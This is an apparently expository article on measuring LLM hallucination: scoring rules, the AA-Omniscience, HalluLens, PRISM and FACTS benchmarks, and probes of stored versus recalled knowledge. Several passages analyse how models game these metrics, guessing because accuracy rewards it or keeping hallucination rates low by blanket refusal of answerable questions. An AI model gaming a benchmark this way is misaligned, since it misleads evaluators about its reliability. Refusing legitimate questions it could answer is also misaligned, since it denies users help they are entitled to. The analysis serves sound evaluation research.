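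The same reasoning gives a break-even point for the other measures. With $m$ attempts so far, F1 is $2c/(n+m)$. One more attempt adds $2q$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 if $q$ is more than half the current F1, or $c/(n+m)$.

| Measure | When answering improves the score, compared with abstaining |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | At any confidence above zero |
| F1 | When confidence exceeds half the model's current F1 |
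| Omniscience Index | When confidence exceeds 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | When confidence exceeds the current attempted accuracy |
| AA hallucination rate | Never |

By this standard, F1 only weakly deters guessing. At GPT-5's score on FACTS Parametric, a guess breaks even if it has a 30% chance of being right, and at GPT-5 mini's score 12% is enough. Attempted accuracy instead encourages models to answer too few questions, because a model can score 100% by answering only one question it is sure of.

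The last row may look odd because replacing an abstention with a correct answer can raise the AA hallucination rate, as replacing it with a wrong answer does. The correct answer removes one response from the denominator, so the rate rises if the model has made any errors elsewhere. The rate therefore makes sense only alongside accuracy, and Artificial Analysis publishes the two together.

### AA-Omniscience

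The benchmark behind the AA hallucination rate uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose questions to test facts that professionals use, such as the heating value of coal coke and the county where the farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case lay. They grade answers against authoritative published sources rather than the training data, so the benchmark is a factuality test in the HalluLens scheme. It also scores abstention.

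A program built on GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions from those sources. When a question about remoteness of damage in contract law could have referred to several cases, the program added the court and the year. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the questions were hard. They acknowledge that questions worded by GPT-5 may favor models from the same family.

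Models answer without documents or tools. They are instructed to give just the answer and, if they do not know it or need more context, to make that clear, since this is better than getting it wrong. The instructions omit the size of the penalty, unlike those Kalai and colleagues proposed. A cautious model might assume that it needs 90% certainty and decline a question it had a 70% chance of answering correctly, giving up an expected 0.4 points each time.

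Grading requires some judgement. On a question about coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A partly correct answer scores zero, the same as an abstention, so a vague answer loses no points. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two names, one of them right, the judge model records an abstention. The judge's instructions are also somewhat inconsistent about numbers. In them, "100.2 million" is correct for a reference of 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct for 28 million.

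Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in November 2025. These were Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. With accuracy $A$ and AA hallucination rate $h$ written as fractions, the definitions give

$$\frac{\text{Omniscience Index}}{100} = A - h(1-A),$$

so any two of the three figures determine the third, apart from rounding. The values marked "about" in the next table come from this identity.

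| Model, November 2025 | Correct (%) | AA hallucination rate (%) | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39 | 81 | About −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked above both because it made fewer errors. Among models with published weights, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not reliably have lower hallucination rates. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science.

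Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with 13 points, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. Its AA hallucination rate was 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, so its accuracy must have been about 54%. It led because it answered far more questions correctly than its rivals, even though it gave wrong answers to most of the rest instead of admitting ignorance.

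### Version 1.1 and the current scores

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revised version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions on the same number of topics as the previous version. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy to distinguish between models, added new questions, and corrected faulty ones. It also replaced the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Luna, and renamed the Omniscience Index the Net Score. Scores fell by two points on average, with a median fall of 0.6, and the company advises against comparing them directly with the old ones.

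Publishing part of the test does not seem to have distorted it so far. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives a correlation of 0.991 between scores on public and private questions across 86 models at launch. This mainly shows that the company chose a representative sample, because the public questions were still new and any leakage would only show up later.

The October figures in the table below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Values marked "about" again follow from the identity.

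| Model and reasoning setting | Date | Correct (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | AA hallucination rate (%) | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | December 2026 | 79 | About 12 | About 57 | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 58 | About 5 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October 2026 | About 65 | About 17 | 50 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026 | 48 | About 2 | 4 | 46 |

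Artificial Analysis rounds the score and the accuracy to whole numbers, so the 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Even at 51%, the best-scoring model gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it fails to get right. There are few such questions, though, and about 13% of its attempts were wrong if none of its answers were partly correct.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest AA hallucination rate in the December table, 4%, at its medium reasoning setting. The 58% accuracy comes from the high setting, where the hallucination rate was 11%. For the medium setting, a weaker source gives only a lower bound on accuracy. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss also says the model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, but the rate is a share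 of only the questions it did not answer correctly. Since it answered at least 45% correctly, it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions.

Whether Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon at the high setting is the better source of facts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of 100 questions, Fable gives about 21 more correct answers than Carbon and about seven more wrong ones. Fable is therefore better unless the harm of a wrong answer outweighs the benefit of roughly three correct ones, as it may well for drug doses or legal citations. That break-even penalty corresponds to answering only when confidence exceeds a threshold of a little under 75%.

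### How very small models reach low rates

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest AA hallucination rate in the December table, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has about 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

A model this small can hardly answer many specialist questions correctly, so almost every question counts in the denominator of the rate. It can then keep the rate low only by declining nearly all of them. For example, if a model gets 5% of the questions right and has an AA hallucination rate of 8%, it must have answered 7.6% of the questions wrongly and either declined or partially answered the other 87%. If it declined all of that 87%, about 60% of its attempts were wrong. Its Net Score would be about −3.

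The low rate may not reflect any awareness of ignorance. The original judge instructions count an empty response as an abstention, so a model that breaks off before answering gets the same grade as one that deliberately declines. A model trained to refuse any question that looks technical would also have a low rate. Distinguishing these cases from self-knowledge would require checking whether the model declines the questions it would have got wrong and answers the ones it would have got right.

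The Omniscience Index is also vulnerable to blanket refusal, though less so. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 in November 2025. No model came close to this, as the two lowest shares of questions attempted were 42% and 65%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one-third. The leading model now scores 67, so a score of 0 no longer looks impressive among the strongest models, but it may still make a small model look better than it is.

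### Does the incentive explain the behaviour?

Kalai and colleagues are right that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, and Cheng and colleagues note that guessing is the best strategy on their own main measure. It is harder to show that this incentive is why models guess. Developers have all faced much the same accuracy-based benchmarks, yet their models abstained on between 1.4% and 67.6% of the FACTS Parametric questions. Even two models from OpenAI differed widely. o4-mini abstained on 10.5% of the questions and answered 69% wrongly, while GPT-5 mini answered only 16% wrongly, though its accuracy was four points lower. So developers can resist the incentive to guess, but their models will rank somewhat lower on accuracy.

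AA-Omniscience tests the argument differently, with instructions that favour abstaining. If models guessed only because they expected to be graded on accuracy, those instructions should have stopped most of the guessing, but in November 2025 GPT-5 still had a hallucination rate of 81%. Kalai and colleagues could reply that training had already ingrained the habit, but the model may also have been unable to tell which of its answers were wrong. It is easier to make a model guess than to make it abstain on the right questions. Epoch AI brought abstentions on SimpleQA Verified below 1% by telling models to treat the test as a guessing game.

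A penalty for wrong answers only works as intended if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a model that is 80% confident will answer, because it expects to gain points. But if it is right only 40% of the time, it will lose 0.2 points per question on average. Its low score then reflects poor calibration, meaning that its confidence does not match its success rate, rather than a tendency to guess when its confidence is low. The Omniscience Index combines calibration, knowledge and caution in one number, so it cannot separate them.

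Google's models provide the best evidence that developers can change this behaviour quickly. Gemini 3 Pro had an AA hallucination rate of 88% in late 2025, and Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% in October 2026. The questions were revised between those dates, but the revision changed most scores too little to explain the drop. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, in January 2026, as *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reported. The timing fits with developers responding to what benchmarks reward, but Google may have had other reasons, such as customer complaints.

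The remedy is also open to objection, because a wrong attempt can be useful when it is easy to check. In its launch post for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis accepted this for coding, where an attempt that might not work can still help, but held that a model should never make up facts. However, a doubtful name or date can also help someone start a search. A grade that treats "I'm not sure, but it could be one of these two" the same as a bare refusal ignores that help.

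Combining the measures can also create unintended incentives. In the current Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the AA hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. If a model like Claude Fable 5.2 answers 790 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 120 wrong and abstains on 90, it scores 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for non-hallucination, or 10.04 in total. If it instead answered ten of those 90 questions correctly and nothing else changed, its accuracy points would rise to 8.00. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, reducing its non-hallucination points to 2.00 and its total to 10.00, even though the model would be more useful.

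The Net Score does not have this flaw, since ten more correct answers in 1,000 always add one point. But it fixes the penalty at 1 for every user. If a benchmark publishes the shares of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers, readers can apply whatever penalty suits their use.

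## Telling a missing fact from a fact the model fails to recall

Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, answers "BMW" about three times in four when asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The example comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of knowledge that models hold but do not express. The Volvo B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The measures in the previous section would all count the answer as wrong without showing why. The model may never have learned who makes the bus, may have learned something false, or may have the right answer in its weights and fail to produce it. The tests below would not all attribute the error to the same cause.

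### Questions that no model could answer

Ignorance is the easiest of these faults to show, because researchers can ask a model about things that don't exist. Bang and colleagues do this in NonExistentRefusal, the third new task in HalluLens. For half of the task, a program takes real names of animals, plants and bacteria from a database of more than 145,000 taxonomic records, and names of medicines from a list of 250,000. It swaps words between these names and checks that each new name isn't in the source. This yields 8,000 names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica".

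For the other half, language models invent businesses, events and product brands. Models often recognise their own inventions as fake, so two models propose names and a third combines them. The team then checks each name with a search engine and keeps the 1,950 that don't appear to exist. A judge model decides whether each answer treats the invented thing as real, and it agreed with human assessors about 95% of the time.

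In April 2025, Llama-3.1-405B treated 6.9% of the names as real, GPT-4o 42.3% and Mistral-7B 86.4%, averaged over the two halves, recombined names and invented businesses, events and brands. These models are now old. All 13 models tested did worse on the recombined names. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of them and 18.7% of the invented businesses, events and brands, perhaps because a fake Latin species name looks just like an obscure real one.

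A low rate can also come from general caution. Setting these results beside the same models' abstentions on PreciseWikiQA, the HalluLens questions about real Wikipedia facts, gives a rough check:

| Model, April 2025 | Declined real questions (%) | Declined nonexistent names (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 57.7 | 54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 59.2 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 93.1 | 36 |
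| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 63.1 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 86.8 | 4 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the second-lowest acceptance rate for fake names of the 13 models, but it declined real questions almost as often as fake ones. GPT-4o accepted far more fake names but separated the two groups of questions much better. The comparison is loose, since the real questions ask for one fact and the fake ones ask for a description, and a model may rightly decline a real question if it lacks the fact. Still, a test of made-up names also needs real names, because a model may decline both. The Gemma 2 models declined every question about a fake medicine, but they also decline to discuss real medicines.

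A model also cannot know the answer when a question concerns an event after its training cutoff or a private record. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of question in a large diagnostic benchmark. One sample question is about Netflix's $82.7 billion acquisition of Warner Bros., and another is a request for the transcript of a French diplomat's remarks at a closed meeting of the UN Security Council. The only accepted answer to either is a marker meaning "no information".

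Questions about recent events become outdated. A model trained on later news may know about the Netflix deal, and it would then be penalised under the answer key for saying so. Questions about private records stay usable for longer, but a model may decline to answer them to protect someone's privacy, whether or not it knows the answer.

The wording of the instructions also matters a great deal. GPT-4o scored 99.4% and 100% on PRISM's two sets of questions about recent events, though a slightly earlier version had accepted 42.3% of the HalluLens names. Under PRISM's published instructions for such questions, the model should output the marker if the information is not in its training data. The HalluLens prompts don't include this instruction and presuppose that the thing exists, as in "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?"

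### Asking the same question again

A wrong answer to a question about a real thing is weak evidence of what the model's weights contain. The simplest check is to ask again and vary the prompt. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used this check to separate ignorance from errors made despite knowing the fact. They gave three small models questions from two established trivia-style datasets, each preceded by three worked examples. Each model answered every question six times, once by always choosing the most likely next word and five times with some randomness. If the correct answer never appeared, they recorded ignorance. If it appeared all six times, they took the model to know the fact. They set aside questions with one to five correct answers.

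They then asked the known questions again with different lead-ins. The mildest was an instruction to be entirely factual and precise. Another, written with typing errors, described a weak student named Bob taking a hard test, and the harshest put three wrong answers before the question. The models got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong across the lead-ins, and between 4% and 12% with the mildest one. Mistral-7B, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean every time, but placed it in the Pacific when told to be factual. The instruction may not explain all of these errors, because that prompt also had one worked example instead of three.

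Simhi and colleagues next tried adding a sentence that asked for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model, dataset and lead-in, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors they had attributed to missing knowledge. Part of this difference follows from the method, since they had defined known questions as ones the model answers correctly given a suitable prompt. But the low figures for the other group show that asking for factual answers does not supply a missing fact. A 2025 follow-up, *HACK*, sorts hallucinations by the model's certainty as well as its knowledge.

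However, six attempts are too few to show that a model doesn't know a fact. On the bus question, Gemma gives "Volvo" a probability of about 1.2%. Its most likely answer is "BMW", and five random samples would miss "Volvo" about 94% of the time, so the procedure would almost certainly record that the model doesn't know.

### Finding answers the model does not give

Gekhman and colleagues searched much more extensively, sampling 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions covered four kinds of fact: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label and a book's author. A judge model graded every answer. If the reference answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it by hand.

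They then asked whether the model could rank the answers, which it might do even if it would never produce the right one. For each question, their measure of knowledge is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}.$$

The result depends on how one scores an answer. One score is the probability that the model generates the answer. Another is the probability it assigns to "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct. Gekhman and colleagues call these external scores. Their internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the model as it processes the question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer.

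For the Volvo B58, the scores were:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
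| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model never generated "Volvo Buses" in the 1,000 samples. When it judged answers instead of generating them, it rated "Volvo Buses" highly, but it rated the wrong answer "BMW Group" just as highly. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. On this evidence, the model encodes the fact but fails to produce it.

This one example is weak evidence, since a random ordering of the six answers would put both correct ones on top one time in fifteen. The probe scored every answer below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no test it would have rejected them all. It may also give higher scores to answers that share a word with the question. The averages are stronger evidence, because the probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of fact, with an average relative lead of 40%. The lead was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models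 differ a good deal in how much knowledge they leave unexpressed.

For an average of 7.2% of questions, the model never generated a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. So repeated failure to produce an answer does not prove that the model lacks it. But the method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders could not use it on GPT-5 or Gemini. It also needs a great deal of computation, and Gekhman and colleagues did not try it on large models.

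### Separating storage from recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) devised a test that uses only a model's answers. They reasoned that a model should reproduce a fact most easily in the context where it learned it. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band whose founders included the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has stored this fact, they give it the article's opening, cut off just before Paterson's name, and let it continue. In a variant, they end the passage with a question about the name.

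To test recall, they remove the passage and ask four questions. Two ask who the bassist was, in different words, and two ask in reverse which band Paterson helped to form. The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It counts as storing the fact if it passes either storage test, and as knowing it only if it passes all four recall questions. They run the recall questions with and without reasoning before the answer, but always test storage without it, so that the model cannot work the fact out. This gives five profiles:

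| Profile | Passes a storage test? | Passes all four recall questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning |
| Recall failure | Yes | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning |
| Encoding failure | No | No |

Among the 13 models tested, the larger ones stored far more facts. Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters, but only 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning.

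Obscure facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

Recall also fell when the question reversed the order in which the article stated the fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. When given four options, models did about as well or better on the reversed questions. They can evidently recognise a link that they often fail to produce, so a multiple-choice test and an open question can lead to different conclusions about the same fact.

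The gap between storage and recall is real, but the pass marks exaggerate it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would pass at least one of two storage tests for 99% of facts, but all four recall questions for only 66%. Real results are not independent, since a model that passes one question about a fact will probably pass the next. Even when only the two questions in the article's direction count, GPT-5 fails to recall 17% of the facts it stores.

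The near-perfect storage rates are also specific to this set of facts. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably learned, and took them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. A benchmark such as SimpleQA, whose questions are obscure and filtered for difficulty, may well contain many more facts that models never stored. The passage may also sometimes help a model guess, although the team tried to exclude guessable answers. For example, the Volvo B58 would be a poor candidate for this test, because the title of any article about the bus contains most of the answer.

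### What reasoning before answering changes

Reasoning helped models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the facts they stored but could not recall directly, even though none of these questions requires a chain of logic. With reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall only 11% to 12% of the facts. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 20.1 points on obscure facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5's deficit on reversed questions shrank from nine points to two.

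Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why reasoning helps. The one that fits their results best is that reasoning brings up related details, which make the stored fact easier to reach. Another is that reasoning makes answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up by luck, but the models trained to reason became more consistent as well as more accurate, which luck would not produce. The third is that models derive the answer from other facts. That should work as well for facts they had not stored, but reasoning recovered no more than about 20% of those. A concurrent 2026 paper, *Thinking to Recall*, attributes the effect to priming by related details and to the extra computation itself.

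The evidence against derivation is weaker than the evidence against luck, because a model that lacks one fact about a band probably lacks the related facts too. Either way, the finding helps explain why DeepSeek's V4-Pro did better on SimpleQA Verified at higher reasoning settings, and a closed-book score without reasoning can badly understate a model's internal knowledge.

Prompting alone does not reliably bring this benefit. The researchers told Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning, to think step by step. The larger models became more likely to give a correct answer at least once over repeated attempts, but they also became less consistent.

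### PRISM and the search for single causes

None of the tests so far picks out a fact that the model learned wrongly. In WikiProfile, a model that absorbed a false birthplace and one that absorbed none both count as encoding failures. PRISM has a separate category for false knowledge. Wu and colleagues divide its 9,448 items into missing knowledge (2,078), wrong knowledge (1,933), reasoning errors (2,995) and failures to follow instructions (2,442). They tested 24 models and call the shortfall from a perfect score the hallucination rate, even when the fault is a broken word limit. The overall figure is the plain average of the four parts:

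| Model, 2026 results | Missing knowledge (%) | Wrong knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) | Instructions (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0 | 17.4 | 25.9 | 17.9 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17.0 | 19.2 | 34.9 | 20.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.4 | 23.2 | 54.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 |

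Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, but GPT-5.2 did better on missing knowledge, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on reasoning and instructions. If each part isolated one cause, as Wu and colleagues intended, a developer could tell from a model's row what to fix. Although 80 human reviewers checked the items, the detailed results give several reasons to doubt that each part isolates one cause.

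The name of the missing-knowledge part is misleading. No model has the transcript of a closed diplomatic meeting, so a good score on a question about one shows that the model admits ignorance, not that it knows more. Most models scored close to 100% on such questions, which cover fictional, recent and private information. About 93% of GPT-5.2's error in this part comes from six subtasks named after existing datasets, including PubMedQA, StrategyQA and SciQ.

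On PRISM's version of SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.3%. Gemini is very unlikely to lack school science that a small 2024 model has, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps the option to answer "no information" or the way the team adapted the questions.

The wrong-knowledge part is just as mixed. It includes 471 questions from TruthfulQA, whose popular misconceptions fit the label, but also 196 items that ask whether a word such as "thread" has the same meaning in two sentences, with instructions not to use world knowledge. DefAn, another older dataset, makes up about an eighth of the items but contributes nearly a third of GPT-5.2's error because every subtask has equal weight. Here too, Llama-3.1-8B did far better than GPT-5.2, scoring 47.7% to its 16.6%.

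A more basic difficulty is that PRISM labels each question with a program's prediction of what kind of mistake a model would make, but the cause of an error depends on the model as well as the question. Simhi and colleagues found that different models go wrong on different questions, and one model may lack a fact that another merely fails to recall. Even Wu and colleagues' example of missing knowledge fits poorly. Given a passage that gives Einstein's birthplace as Paris, Qwen3-4B recalls in its reasoning that he was born in Ulm but still answers "Paris".

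The Volvo B58 question would belong in PRISM's wrong-knowledge part, which covers confusion between things with the same name. The mistake fits that description, but PRISM defines wrong knowledge as incorrect information stored in the model, and the probe results suggest that Gemma stores the correct answer. PRISM is therefore more useful as a broad set of tests, with each subtask read separately, than as a way to diagnose what causes a mistake.

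### What each diagnosis calls for

A model that lacks a fact needs a document or a search tool, and it should abstain if it has neither. Better prompts will not help much. Developers can also train a larger model or add the missing material to the training data. Until they do, penalties for wrong answers give them a reason to teach the model to abstain.

A fact learned wrongly is harder to deal with, because the model may have no internal signal that it is wrong. Repeating the question won't expose the error if the model gives the same false answer each time. A consistent false answer also doesn't prove that the model learned a falsehood, as Gemma's preference for BMW shows. Tracing the answer to the training data, as Ravichander and colleagues attempted, would be better evidence, but few developers publish that data. In practice the remedy is a reliable outside source, provided the model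 follows it when it conflicts with what the model learned.

If the model stores the fact but fails to recall it, reasoning is the best-supported remedy, though it makes answers slower and more expensive. Generating many answers and picking the best is less promising. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, so generating the right answer is as much of an obstacle as choosing it.

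A remedy for one kind of error can also make others worse. Wu and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on worked mathematics problems. Its error rate fell from 95.0% to 89.1% in mathematics, but rose from 12.0% to 29.6% on missing knowledge and from 43.2% to 67.0% on wrong knowledge. Developers should therefore rerun the knowledge tests after any such change. The higher error rates do not contradict the gains from reasoning in GPT-5 and Gemini, whose developers trained them far more extensively.

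Whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know who makes the Volvo B58, since a page about the bus would supply the answer in either case. The distinction matters more to a developer choosing between adding facts to a model and improving its recall of the facts it already stores. The evidence now favours improving recall for the strongest models and well-documented facts, but nobody has yet shown the same for obscure facts outside Wikipedia.

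## Checking answers against a supplied document

A model given a page about the Volvo B58 can find the bus's maker there, but it still has to read the page correctly and add nothing of its own. In tests of this skill, the test-builder generally supplies a text and tells the model to answer a question about it, or summarise it, using only that text. A grader then looks for any claim in the answer that the text does not support. Some grading programs first split the answer into separate claims, as Bang and colleagues did for LongWiki. Others have a judge model read the whole answer and return one verdict.

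Checking answers against a supplied document is in principle easier than grading them from memory, because the grader doesn't need to know whether a claim is true. But a long answer can contain dozens of claims, most of them paraphrases, and judge models are rather poor at spotting the unsupported ones.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, the document test in Google's FACTS suite, requires long answers about long documents. Human writers took texts from the web on subjects such as finance, medicine and law, and wrote requests for answers, summaries or rewrites. The longest texts are 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), or roughly 24,000 English words. One request, about a text on federal marijuana prosecutions, asks what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, concluded. The writers avoided requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning,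 so most failures should come from misreading the text or adding to it.

Each request comes with an instruction to use only the supplied text. A judge model then reads the text, the request and the answer. Under Cheng and colleagues' definition, an answer passes if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support, and fails otherwise.

Long answers are more likely to fail under this rule. If each claim has an independent 99% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims passes 95% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 74%. A model that writes more can therefore score lower even if each of its claims is just as likely to be supported.

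A model could also exploit the rule by saying almost nothing. In one example, the document is a company's annual report and the user asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded in the report but gives no reasons. The judges therefore also check whether each answer addresses the request, and an evasive answer counts as inaccurate even if it is fully grounded.

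The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, dates from December 2025. It uses the same prompts as v1, which appeared about a year earlier. Google replaced the judge models Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' instructions. A model's score, before evasive answers are removed, is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Cheng and colleagues use more than one judge because models tend to favour their own output.

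### How often the judges are right

Cheng and colleagues chose the new judges by comparing several models with human raters on 320 answers. The precision and recall they report imply that the raters found 252 answers grounded and 68 ungrounded. The two columns of counts below are derived from the same figures, and the last row adds a hypothetical judge that marks every answer as grounded.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) | Accuracy (%) | F1, ungrounded class | Macro-F1 |
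|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (v1) | 10 | 3 | 80.9 | 24.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o (v1) | 20 | 29 | 75.9 | 34.2 | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v1) | 19 | 54 | 67.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (v2) | 33 | 42 | 75.9 | 46.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 (v2) | 46 | 69 | 71.6 | 50.3 | 65.2 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 78.8 | 0 | 44.1 |

Accuracy is misleading here. The imaginary judge is right more often than either v2 judge because most of the answers were grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest accuracy in the table but missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers.

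The F1 score for the ungrounded class combines two things: how many of the ungrounded answers the judge caught (recall), and how many of the answers it failed were really ungrounded (precision). Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 75 answers and was right about 33 of them, so its precision was 44% and its recall 49%. Its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 33}{75 + 68} \approx 0.46.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the F1 for the grounded class, which was 84.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It gives the two classes equal weight even though grounded answers were almost four times as common. The new judges are clearly better than the old ones by this measure, but human raters considered more than half of the answers that each new judge failed to be grounded. The new judges may also do slightly worse on new answers, since Cheng and colleagues used these same 320 answers to pick them from about a dozen combinations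 of model and instructions.

Some of the errors cancel out in the final score. Before any check for evasion, the v2 judges would give this set of answers an average score of 70.3%, and the v1 judges 85.9%, compared with 78.8% from the human raters. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and a lower score on v2 doesn't mean a model has got worse.

What matters more for comparing models is that the errors shrink the differences between them. The v2 judges passed 78.0% of the grounded answers on average, and 41.9% of the ungrounded ones. If a share $g$ of a model's answers is really grounded, and the judges err at the same rates on every model, its expected score before the evasion check is

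$$S = 0.780\,g + 0.419\,(1-g) = 0.419 + 0.361\,g.$$

A real lead of ten points would then appear as 3.6 points, and a model that never strayed from the document would score only 78%. The top score in December 2025 was 74.2%, so there may be less room for improvement than it appears. The formula is only a rough guide, because it cannot give a score below 41.9%, yet OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored below 37%. Either the judges disqualified many of these models' answers as evasive, or the judges' error rates differ between models.

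Close scores would be hard to compare if the judges' error rates differed between models. For example, if the judges wrongly failed 22% of one model's grounded answers and 25% of another's, the two scores would differ by more than two points even if both models were equally faithful. The margins published with the scores, about two points either way for most models, probably account only for the number of questions. A gap of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better grounded than another.

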